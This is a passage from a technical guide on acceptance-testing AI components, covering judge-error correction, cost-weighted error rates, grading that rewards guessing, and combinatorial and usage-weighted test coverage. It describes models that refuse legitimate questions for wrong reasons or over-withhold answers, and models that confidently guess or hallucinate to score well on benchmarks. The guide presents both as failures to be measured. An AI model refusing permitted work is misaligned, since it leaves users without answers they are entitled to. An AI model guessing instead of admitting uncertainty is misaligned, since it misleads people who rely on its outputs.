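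A model may also refuse for the wrong reason, such as by replying "I can't give legal advice" to a question about a missing clause. This isn't wrongful output, because the model withheld an answer, but the user doesn't learn that the clause is missing. The model might well give the same reply when the clause is there. RefusalBench marks such refusals as failures, but a buyer will learn more by recording the withholding and the reason separately. For example, if the invoice reader returns "Outside range" for a cropped invoice, nobody pays a wrong total, but a clerk wastes time on the wrong problem before asking the supplier for a complete copy.

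### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can miss a response that withheld an answer, or mistake an answer for withholding. To measure both errors, people label a sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of withheld responses that it labels as withheld. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of responses containing output that it labels as output.

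*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows how these errors distort a reported rate. The paper deals with judges of correctness, but the formula works for any yes-or-no label. If the true rate of withholding is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first term counts the withheld responses that the judge recognises, and the second counts the answers that it mistakes for withholding. Solving for the true rate gives

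$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a corrected rate of this kind with a confidence interval.

Suppose people label 200 of the contract assistant's responses to negative cases, 100 of which withheld an answer and 100 of which gave one. The judge recognises 98 of the withheld responses but only 72 of the answers, because it takes the other 28, mostly hedged, for withholding. It then reports that the assistant withheld on 84% of all the negative cases. The corrected rate is

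$$\frac{0.84 + 0.72 - 1}{0.98 + 0.72 - 1} = \frac{0.56}{0.70} = 80\%$$

so the assistant produced wrongful output on 20% of the negative cases, not 16%.

The judge's errors also make systems look more alike. A second assistant that actually withholds on 50% of the negative cases would appear to withhold on 63%, so the true gap of 30 percentage points between the two assistants would appear to be 21.

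The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labelled sample as on the full test. Responses to positive cases are usually plainer, so the same judge might recognise 98% of the answers in them. If the assistant withholds on 5% of the positive cases, the judge will mark about 6.8% as withheld. Correcting that figure with the 72% recognition rate from the negative cases would give an over-withholding rate of about −30%, which is impossible. The tester should measure the judge's errors separately for positive and negative cases, and again for each system, because one assistant may hedge more than another.

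A better judge makes fewer errors but still needs checking. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on a set of response comparisons called LLMBar. A measure of bias from adding harmless filler was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models, which is still enough to matter.

Taking a majority vote among more judges helps less than one might expect, because judges often make the same mistakes. The study found that judges sharing a prompt made correlated errors even when they came from different model families. If the prompt has no rule for hedged answers, five judges may all misread such an answer. When a test has only a few hundred short responses, having people read them all may be simplest.

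### The two headline rates

Once every case has a grade, the tester can calculate two rates:

$$\text{wrongful output rate} = \frac{\text{negative cases with output}}{\text{all negative cases}}$$

$$\text{over-withholding rate} = \frac{\text{positive cases without output}}{\text{all positive cases}}$$

Suppose the buyer tests two invoice readers, System A and System B, on 400 positive and 200 negative cases.

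| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases: correct total | 372 | 340 |
| Positive cases: wrong total | 28 | 12 |
| Positive cases: withheld | 0 | 48 |
| Negative cases: returned a total | 200 | 20 |
| Negative cases: withheld | 0 | 180 |
| **Over-withholding rate** | **0%** | **12%** |
| **Wrongful output rate** | **100%** | **10%** |

The buyer needs both rates because a component can get a perfect score on one by always returning a total and on the other by never returning one. The buyer should also see the share of positive cases with a wrong total, which is 7% for A and 3% for B.

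A single accuracy figure would depend on how many negative cases the tester included. A did the right thing in 372 of the 600 cases (62%) and B in 520 (87%). But if only 5% of invoices in use are negative, the same headline rates give accuracies of 88.4% for A and 85.3% for B, which puts A ahead. The two headline rates don't change with the mix of cases. Neither accuracy figure reflects that a wrong total costs ten times as much as handling an invoice by hand.

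### What the errors cost

The buyer estimates the cost in use by combining the measured rates with the expected share of negative invoices, here 5%. A wrong total costs 10 units on either kind of invoice, and withholding on a positive invoice costs 1 unit. Withholding on a negative invoice costs nothing, since a person would have to deal with that invoice whichever system the buyer chose.

System A returns a wrong total on 7% of positive invoices and on every negative one, so its expected cost per invoice is

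$$0.95 \times 0.07 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 1.00 \times 10 = 0.665 + 0.500 = 1.165$$

System B returns a wrong total on 3% of positive invoices, withholds on 12% of them, and returns a total for 10% of negative invoices:

$$0.95 \times (0.03 \times 10 + 0.12 \times 1) + 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 10 = 0.399 + 0.050 = 0.449$$

A system that never answers leaves every positive invoice to a clerk:

$$0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$$

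Over 1,000 invoices, A would cost 1,165 units, B would cost 449, and a system that never answers, which is the same as no automation, would cost 950. A reads more totals correctly than B, but the buyer would be better off with no automation than with A. If correct withholding also cost 1 unit, B's cost would rise to 494 and the cost of never answering to 1,000, so B would still cost the least and A the most.

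A becomes the better choice if wrong totals are cheap enough. With an error cost of $C$ in place of 10, A costs $0.1165C$ and B costs $0.0335C + 0.114$. The two are equal when

$$0.083\,C = 0.114, \quad\text{so}\quad C \approx 1.4$$

A is therefore cheaper only if a wrong total costs less than about 1.4 times as much as manual handling. That could be true if the total fills in a draft that a clerk checks anyway. Without negative invoices, the threshold would rise to 3 times, so a test that left them out would make A look suitable for more uses than it is.

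The comparison also depends on the share of invoices that are negative. At an error cost of 10, A is better than no automation only if fewer than about 2.9% of invoices are negative. B costs less than A at any share.

The clerks will find that B's "no result" records are wrong more often than they were in the test. Out of 10,000 invoices, B withholds on 12% of the 9,500 positive ones (1,140) and 90% of the 500 negative ones (450), so only 450 of its 1,590 "no result" records, or about 28%, are correct. In the test, 180 out of 228, or 79%, were correct, because a third of the test cases were negative, compared with 5% of the invoices.

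*AbstentionBench* calls this share precision. A buyer needs to recalculate a test's precision figure for the mix of inputs they expect. A precision of 28% doesn't make B a bad purchase, because the penalty is 1 unit for an unnecessary "no result" and 10 for a wrong total. But clerks who find a legible total on most of the invoices they receive may start filling in totals for cropped ones too, so the buyer should warn them.

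### Error rate against answer rate

If the supplier lowers B's confidence threshold, B will answer more invoices and make more errors. To compare thresholds, testers plot the error rate among B's outputs against its answer rate, with one point for each threshold. Papers on selective prediction call this a risk–coverage curve.

Suppose B's current threshold is 90%, and the supplier also runs the 600 invoices at 80% and 97%. In the last three columns, we assume that 5% of invoices are negative.

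| Threshold | Positive cases: correct / wrong / withheld | Negative cases with output | Answer rate | Errors among outputs | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 360 / 16 / 24 | 50 | 90.6% | 5.6% | 0.562 |
| 90% | 340 / 12 / 48 | 20 | 84.1% | 4.0% | 0.449 |
| 97% | 280 / 8 / 112 | 10 | 68.7% | 3.1% | 0.481 |

The 90% threshold, which Chow's rule gives for these costs, is the cheapest of the three. The 97% threshold has the lowest error rate but costs more, because avoiding 4 wrong totals on the 400 positive invoices requires clerks to handle 64 more of them.

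One threshold gives only one point on the curve, which isn't enough to tell whether a system can distinguish reliable outputs from unreliable ones or is just cautious. A's only point is a 100% answer rate with an 11.7% error rate. If A also reported its confidence, the tester could withhold its least confident totals until its answer rate matched B's, then compare their error rates. If A's confidence were unrelated to whether its totals were correct, its error rate would stay near 11.7% no matter how many totals the tester withheld.

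Moon adds a break-even line to such a plot. On a scale where a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$, the gain over never answering is

$$\text{answer rate} \times (\text{accuracy of the answers} - t)$$

A system is worth using only if its answers are correct more often than $t$. For the invoice reader, $t$ is 0.9. B's outputs are 96.0% correct and A's are 88.3% correct, so only B exceeds the threshold.

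An acceptance test applies to one frozen version of the component, and therefore to one point on the curve. The buyer should choose the threshold using other labelled invoices, because the best threshold for these 600 may partly reflect chance. Those invoices have to resemble the ones the component will process. Moon set thresholds using one collection of trivia questions and applied them to another, and the results at the 75% threshold were worse than when a line added to the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply.

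### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Much of the published evidence on language models comes from tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading encourages models to make things up. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is never worse and is usually better. A model that answers "I don't know" when it doesn't know will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

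Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Developers use scores like these to choose models and training methods, so adding a few specialised tests of hallucination (confident false statements) won't outweigh the reward for guessing on all the other benchmarks.

The team proposes stating a confidence target in the question itself. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and explains that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for an answer is then

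$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ a mistake costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. The last of these matches the invoice example. Compared with withholding, a correct total saves the buyer 1 unit and a wrong one loses 9.

Many tests have penalised wrong answers before, but telling the model the penalty is new. How cautious a model should be depends on its use. Without a stated threshold for answering, a cautious model is best for some uses and a bolder one for others. When the threshold is stated, a single model could in principle do well at every threshold by changing how often it answers.

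In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tried to reduce hallucinations by having each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

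The four models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. Without the extra method, at penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all scored less than the zero points a model would get by always abstaining.

### Replies to the proposal

Critics question whether models follow a stated threshold, though the arithmetic isn't in dispute. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions. At a threshold of 75%, models given only the rule abstained on an average of 20% of a 500-question subset. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

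The models had therefore responded to the wording, not the threshold. Without the extra line, up to 40% of a model's decisions were inconsistent across thresholds, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they did not have to estimate it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037.

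Larger models respond more to the confidence threshold. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose, though GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when it only had to be 10% sure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence, calculated from its output probabilities, was the best single predictor of when it abstained, so the difficulty isn't a complete lack of information about confidence.

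A buyer can check whether the model follows a stated threshold by running the same cases with two different thresholds. If the abstention rate hardly changes, the developers should put the threshold in code outside the model. Any threshold instruction used in the test also has to stay in the prompt afterward.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) accepts the argument about grading but treats it as only part of the explanation. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the correct output on every possible input, and it notes that people who rate responses during training prefer ones that agree with them. Changing the benchmarks wouldn't fix that preference.

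OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. This conflicts less with Xu's proof than it seems to, because the proof covers any mismatch with the correct output, including "I don't know" when the question has an answer. The difference between an abstention and a wrong answer matters to a buyer, since the abstention costs 1 unit and the wrong answer costs 10.

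### An index that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, an index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows how deducting points for wrong answers affects model rankings. The original version had 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces an example prompt, which tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

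Under the current scoring, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and declining does neither, which gives a net score from −100 to 100. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, not how often its answers are wrong.

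Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results from late October. The table adds two figures calculated from the published ones: the share of all questions each model got wrong, and the penalty per question, using the invoice reader's penalties of 10 units for a wrong answer and 1 for no full answer.

| Model | Net score | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Cost at 10 to 1 |
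|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 1.91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 0.71 |

Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly, Carbon has the highest net score and Argon has the lowest penalty. (The 65% for Opus 5.5 follows from its net score and hallucination rate.) With these penalty weights, Opus 5.5 would do worse than a system that never answers, which receives a penalty of 1 unit per question. The net score doesn't show this because it subtracts only 1 point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

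Newer models are not always more cautious. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on these questions, but reported a hallucination rate of 59%, up from 50% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. More capable models did not always have better net scores in the first results either. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that the older Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than several models that surpassed it on most other tests.

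Artificial Analysis (2026) gives more weight to accuracy than to caution in its overall ranking of models, with accuracy on AA-Omniscience making up 10% of the ranking and avoiding hallucinations making up 5%.

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, so all of them are positive cases under the definitions used in acceptance testing. A low hallucination rate shows that a model often declines when it can't recall the answer, but not whether it would notice that a contract lacks a clause or that a photograph lacks a total.

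## Establishing coverage of the expected operating conditions

An error rate applies only to the kinds of input in the test. If none of System B's 400 legible invoices was in Swedish kronor, the 3% rate of wrong totals does not measure how well the system handles kronor invoices, even if the operating conditions allow them. The tester can find such gaps by listing the conditions that could affect performance and checking which combinations of them the test cases cover.

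### Mapping test cases to conditions

The tester starts by listing every condition that could change how well the component performs, and then divides each one into a few values. For the invoice reader, the list might look like this:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Language | German, English, both on one invoice |
| Capture method | Flatbed scanner, sheet-fed scanner, phone camera |
| Currency | Euro, US dollar, Swedish krona |
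| Image quality | Clear, creased, faint but legible |
| Layout (where the total is) | Foot of a single page, top of the page, side box, last of several pages |

Image quality varies continuously, so the tester has to divide it into ranges before measuring coverage. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains this step for machine learning in general. Each range needs a written rule so that different people sort the same invoice the same way. The table lists only valid values. Separate negative cases test invalid values one at a time, such as an invoice in Polish.

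There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 combinations of these values, and each is a cell that a test case can fill. The tester then removes only the combinations that can't occur. All 324 can occur here, but if the buyer replaced the sheet-fed scanner with PDF files exported from accounting software, the tester would remove 36 cells because an exported file can't be creased. Rare combinations stay, such as a faint photograph of a bilingual invoice in kronor.

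Next, the tester assigns each test case to its cell, counts the cases in each cell and reports the empty ones. Negative cases need a separate map, because a component might correctly withhold output on cropped scans but invent totals for cropped photographs, and a test with only cropped scans would miss this. If the tester makes matched pairs, each pair fills the same cell on both maps.

### Covering every pair of values

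Few buyers can fill 324 cells, so testers often aim instead to cover every pair of values, such as a phone camera with a faint image. The four conditions with three values each form six pairings, and each pairing has 9 value pairs, which makes 54. Layout forms 12 value pairs with each of those four conditions, which adds 48 and brings the total to 102.

One invoice has a value for all five conditions and so covers 10 pairs at once. At least 12 invoices are necessary, because layout and language alone form 12 pairs and each invoice can contain only one of them. In this example, 12 are also enough:

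| Case | Language | Capture | Currency | Quality | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | German | Flatbed | Euro | Clear | Foot |
| 2 | English | Sheet-fed | Dollar | Creased | Foot |
| 3 | Both | Phone | Krona | Faint | Foot |
| 4 | German | Flatbed | Dollar | Faint | Top |
| 5 | English | Sheet-fed | Krona | Clear | Top |
| 6 | Both | Phone | Euro | Creased | Top |
| 7 | German | Sheet-fed | Krona | Creased | Side box |
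| 8 | English | Phone | Euro | Faint | Side box |
| 9 | Both | Flatbed | Dollar | Clear | Side box |
| 10 | German | Phone | Dollar | Clear | Last page |
| 11 | English | Flatbed | Krona | Creased | Last page |
| 12 | Both | Sheet-fed | Euro | Faint | Last page |

Software testers call a set like this a covering array, and free tools generate them. If one of the cases is impossible, the tester can't simply delete it, because its other pairs of values may not appear in any other case. If the component misreads case 8, the cause could be any one of its values or any combination. The tester can change one value at a time, for example by scanning the same invoice instead of photographing it, to find out which values matter.

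A single coverage percentage can hide a large gap. A suite with no kronor invoices misses 13 pairs but can still cover the other 89, so its pair coverage could be as high as 87% even though one of the three currencies is untested. A worked example in slides from NIST (2023), the US standards institute, has the same problem on a smaller scale. Four tests of four on-off variables cover 19 of the 24 possible value pairs, or 79%, but they cover all the value pairs for only two of the six pairings of variables, and just half of them for one pairing. A tester should therefore list the missing pairs.

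A test set that covers all pairs can still miss combinations of three. The five conditions have 324 three-way combinations (coincidentally, also the number of combinations of all five), and the 12 invoices contain 120 of them. Covering all 324 three-way combinations would take at least 36 invoices.

### How many conditions combine to cause a failure

Studies of failures in ordinary software support covering small combinations of conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises research from 1999 to 2004 which found that one or two conditions triggered most failures, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. A two-condition failure might occur only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. According to The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software*, two interacting variables triggered between 70% and 95% of failures in applications such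 as medical devices and web browsers. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reviewed the evidence and found no failure that needed seven conditions.

If no failure requires more than six conditions to occur together, testing every six-way combination is nearly as good as testing every possible combination. Pairwise testing covers only two-way combinations, and NIST warns that many failures appear only when more than two conditions hold.

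This reasoning depends on how ordinary programs fail. If the faulty line of code runs whenever altitude is zero and volume is low, one test with those values will reveal the fault. A learned component may read 95 out of 100 faint photographs correctly and misread the other 5, so one success with a faint photograph is very little evidence that it will read others correctly.

Learned components sometimes fail because of a combination of conditions. NIST's slides quote reports of self-driving failures in which a camera missed a white truck against a bright sky, a combination of two conditions. They also quote reports of sensors missing street signs because of three conditions: the car's angle, the rain and the direction of the sun.

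Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how often this happens in models that answer questions about images. They changed the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the wording of the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, which gave 400 combinations of image and wording changes for each of 1,500 questions. They ran every combination on four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters.

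Two of the models, both versions of Qwen, answered 540 and 658 of the questions correctly both in the original form and under all 40 single changes. They failed fewer than 0.6% of the tests that combined changes to those questions, but one model failed at least one combination on 28.7% of its questions and the other on 25.8%. In one case, a model still gave the right colour when the researchers slightly blurred the image or garbled a few letters of the question, but changed its answer from black to brown when they did both.

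Chance doesn't explain the result, even though counting a single failure in 400 tests is a harsh standard. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again. The failures were also concentrated in certain questions. At the first model's failure rate, evenly spread failures would have affected about 87% of its questions, more than the actual share.

With 25 combinations per question, pairwise covering arrays found an average of 53% of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% and 68%, more than the best of the 64 arrays tried. Testing in an order learned from earlier failures in other models found about 80%. A buyer who has tested previous versions or rival products should therefore start with the combinations that caused failures before. Milder changes still need testing, because 14.1% and 11.4% of the questions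 that passed all 25 tests at maximum strength failed under some weaker combination.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for average accuracy. The researchers tested four image classifiers and one text classifier with one or two changes at a time, then trained a small statistical model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four changes. The overall estimates were off by less than 7%, but errors reached about 11 percentage points where all three changes were severe. The method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs.

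The two studies are compatible because Arif and colleagues predict the share of inputs that will fail under a combination of conditions, while Wan and Wang look for the particular inputs that do. Arif and colleagues also give a way to check whether two conditions interact. If a component correctly reads 90% of photographed invoices and 80% of faint ones, and the conditions act independently, it should read about 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of invoices that are both photographed and faint. If it reads only 50%, the conditions make each other worse, and the tester should add more invoices that combine them.

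Training data is not a reliable guide to where a component will be weak. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of several classical machine learning methods, found that performance could rise or fall when some combinations were more common than others, and that adding data didn't always help.

### Testing in proportion to use

A set of 12 invoices that covers all pairs contains as many faint invoices as clear ones. If 80% of real invoices are clear, the component's accuracy on that set won't match its accuracy in use. This is the main objection to combinatorial testing in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026). On this view, an accuracy figure for an AI system is meaningless unless the test cases occur in the same proportions as they do in the intended environment.

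Wiesbrock's example is a system that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its supplier has promised a customer in Germany 90% accuracy. Two testers each choose 1,000 photographs.

| Photographs | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In proportion to Germany's dogs and cats (3 to 4) | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

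The first tester would accept the system and the second would reject it, even though both ran the test correctly. The customer can answer their question only with the third figure.

In practice, nobody has a table of how often every combination of conditions occurs, so Wiesbrock proposes building one from simpler facts. The modeller first lists the things that can appear in the environment and their properties in an ontology. For a self-driving train, this includes tracks, signals, road crossings and weather. The modeller then adds how often each value occurs on its own, such as the share of days with snow, which public statistics often provide.

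The modeller then specifies the dependencies. Some are strict rules, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are tendencies, such as higher temperatures around midday, which the modeller describes with a curve and a setting for how closely the real values follow it. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination. It keeps the stated frequency of each single value and fits the dependencies as closely as those frequencies allow. Testers can draw combinations at random from this distribution and turn each into a test case. Wiesbrock calls the whole model a probabilistically extended ontology.

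Dependencies between conditions matter for invoices too. Suppose 10% of invoices are in kronor and 30% are in English. If currency and language were independent, 3% of invoices would be both in kronor and in English. But if Swedish suppliers write almost all their invoices to this buyer in English, the share is close to 10%.

The modeller also has to decide when to stop dividing conditions into finer values. Wiesbrock says to continue until the component is about equally likely to fail on any input within a class. If it misreads 2% of faint invoices from laser printers and 20% of those from receipt printers, "faint" is too broad. Wiesbrock concedes that teams can hardly ever meet this standard systematically and advises making the model as fine as is practical.

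The evidence comes from two experiments in an earlier paper, *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024). The first tested an object detector on image sets that covered all two-way, three-way and four-way combinations of labels. The sets matched the original data less closely as the combinations included more labels, and none reproduced the developer's quality figures.

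The second experiment used a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, with a stated accuracy of about 95.5%. Choosing attribute combinations evenly gave a clearly different accuracy. Choosing them by how often each attribute occurs gave a result much closer to the stated figure, even when the frequencies were estimates based on web statistics and the researchers' own experience. Adding the dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. These results suggest that rough frequencies are useful. But the test images came from the network's own training set, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 95.5% would hold on a real street.

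### Making one suite serve both purposes

Covering conditions evenly helps a tester find those under which a component fails, while sampling them in proportion to how often they occur in use helps the tester estimate how often it will fail. A buyer needs to know both. Wiesbrock's report gives an example in which the overall rate is not enough. A railway system is allowed to miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, so the system roughly meets the overall requirement while missing people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. Wiesbrock therefore wants developers to prove the rate separately for each group.

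Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, US researchers who promote combinatorial testing, write in *Ensuring Reliability Through Combinatorial Coverage Measures* (2024) that testers also need to measure whether tests represent the inputs a system will meet in the real world.

One suite can answer both questions if the tester records the conditions of every case and weights the results. If a class of inputs $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of real use and the component's error rate on it is $e_i$, the error rate in use is

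$$\sum_i w_i\,e_i$$

Either tester of the dog and cat system could have calculated 90.7% by giving dogs a weight of 3/7 and cats a weight of 4/7.

In the invoice reader example, we assume that System B's 400 positive cases were a random sample of past invoices. The tester then runs System B on another 300 legible invoices, 100 at each of three levels of image quality.

| Image quality | Share in use | Correct | Wrong total | Withheld | Cost per invoice |
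|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 90 | 2 | 8 | 0.28 |
| Creased | 15% | 70 | 6 | 24 | 0.84 |
| Faint | 5% | 50 | 10 | 40 | 1.40 |

B returned a wrong total for 18 of the 300 invoices, or 6%. With the weights, the rate is

$$0.80 \times 2\% + 0.15 \times 6\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 3\%$$

which matches the 3% from the random sample. The over-withholding rate similarly falls from 24% to 12%.

The even set also reveals something that the random sample could not. A faint invoice costs 1.40 units when B reads it but only 1 unit when a clerk does, so the buyer should send faint invoices straight to a clerk. The average cost of a legible invoice would then fall from 0.42 to 0.40. The random sample of 400 would have contained only about 20 faint invoices with about 2 wrong totals, too few to support that decision. (The buyer would also need a reliable way to recognise faint invoices before B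 reads them.)

The accuracy of a weighted result depends on the accuracy of the shares used as weights. For example, if 15% of invoices were faint and 70% were clear, the rate of wrong totals would be 3.8%. The estimate is also less precise when a few test cases represent a large share of real use, so a tester has to allow for this when setting sample sizes.

Weighting also cannot make up for cells that have no test cases. If 5% of real invoices fall into such cells, the component could be right on all of them or none, so its overall accuracy is uncertain by 5 percentage points.

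### Estimating how much of real use the sample missed

A random sample of real inputs can be used to estimate how large that uncovered share is. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, adapt a method called Good–Turing estimation, which statisticians use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $n$ is the number of inputs in the sample and $f_1$ is the number of cells that contain exactly one of them, the share of future inputs that will fall into unseen cells is about

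$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 20 combinations of conditions each appear only once in a sample of 400 invoices, about 5% of future invoices will have a combination that the sample missed. The sample came close to missing each combination that appears only once, so if there are many of these, it probably missed others entirely.

Pal and colleagues also count cells that have some data but not enough. In data from wearable motion sensors, they estimate that about 95% of use falls into cells with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in a sample of 275 hospital admissions sorted by main diagnosis.

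Those figures depend heavily on how finely the researchers divided the conditions. In one of the motion datasets, the number of observed cells rose from 14 to 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity, and the poorly covered share also rose. Fine enough divisions would make almost any dataset look poorly covered, while very coarse ones would hide gaps in the data. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list of conditions.

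### What published guidance asks for

Two criteria in *Statement 26* of the Australian Government's technical standard cover this work. Agencies "should" meet both, a weaker requirement than the "must" that applies to other criteria in the same statement.

Under Criterion 93, agencies should define how they will measure test coverage. They should identify the limits of existing coverage measures and have a way to measure how much of the code the tests run, including added parts such as prompts and post-processing. They should also trace test cases to requirements, design and risks to find gaps. For the invoice reader, tracing would show that the rule about totals over 50,000 had no test case.

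Under Criterion 94, agencies should have a strategy for making their testing adequate, though full coverage may not be viable for an AI system. The criterion suggests combinatorial testing when there are too many possible inputs to try them all, automation, and a mix of real and synthetic data. Agencies should also record how much real-world testing they did and why they chose those cases, and determine the statistical significance of the results. The criterion thus includes both sides of the argument above. It doesn't specify whether to cover pairs or larger combinations, or what percentage is enough, so the buyer has to decide both.

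*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is an assessment catalogue for developers and auditors from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Its chapter on reliability separately covers performance in standard cases, robustness, intercepting errors and estimating uncertainty. For each, developers analyse the risks, set objectives and criteria for meeting them, and document their measures for the data, the model, the surrounding system and its operation. Good results on ordinary invoices, for example, would therefore not count as evidence of how a system handles damaged ones.

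The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, published by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, draws the distinction most directly by listing coverage and uniformity as separate qualities of a dataset. Coverage means the data includes enough examples of every situation that matters, and uniformity means situations appear about as often as they do in use. A dataset can have one quality and lack the other, as the 12 invoices and a purely random sample both do.

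### Neuron coverage

Some researchers measure coverage inside the model instead. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons activated by at least one test case}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

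The idea of measuring which neurons the tests activate comes from code coverage, which measures how many lines of a program the tests run. If a line has never run, the tests can't have found a fault in it, so low code coverage is a clear warning. The comparison is weak because a neural network has no separate line for each rule. An invoice with a visible total and a copy folded to hide the total may activate nearly the same neurons, even though the correct responses differ. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that the strict code coverage rules for life-critical aviation software don't suit neural networks, where the input is what matters.

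*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) tried to refine the measure with DeepCT, which counts combinations of active neurons, but evaluated it only on pairs. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that counting these combinations can take a lot of computation for large models. It also describes later methods that cover combinations of labels or learned features, which brings the measure closer to the input.

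Raising neuron coverage doesn't reliably expose more defects. Wan and Wang cite an evaluation in which higher coverage may not mean better defect detection, so they judge a test suite by the failures it finds. Arif and colleagues object that the measure doesn't correspond to meaningful changes in the input, such as blur or darkness. Wiesbrock accepts that looking inside the network may point to systematic errors, but finds that it can't establish whether the system performs well enough in its intended environment.

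Neuron coverage is also hard to use in an acceptance test because many suppliers run their models on their own servers, where buyers can't inspect the neurons. A buyer who is told that neuron coverage was 95% still doesn't know whether anyone tested the model on a photograph taken with a phone. Neuron coverage may still help developers look for unusual inputs, but it shouldn't count towards acceptance.

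### Conditions that nobody listed

Every measure of input coverage depends on the list of conditions. Suppose some suppliers stamp "RECEIVED" across the total. If stamps aren't on the list, a suite can fill all 324 cells without containing any stamped invoices, and the report will show full coverage.

A random sample of real invoices can catch some conditions that the list omits. If 2% of invoices have a stamp across the total, a sample of 400 will contain about 8 of them, even if nobody thought to list stamps. It therefore makes sense to draw a random sample first, map it to the cells, and then add cases for the missing pairs. The random sample gives the error rate in use, and the added cases show how the component handles rare conditions.

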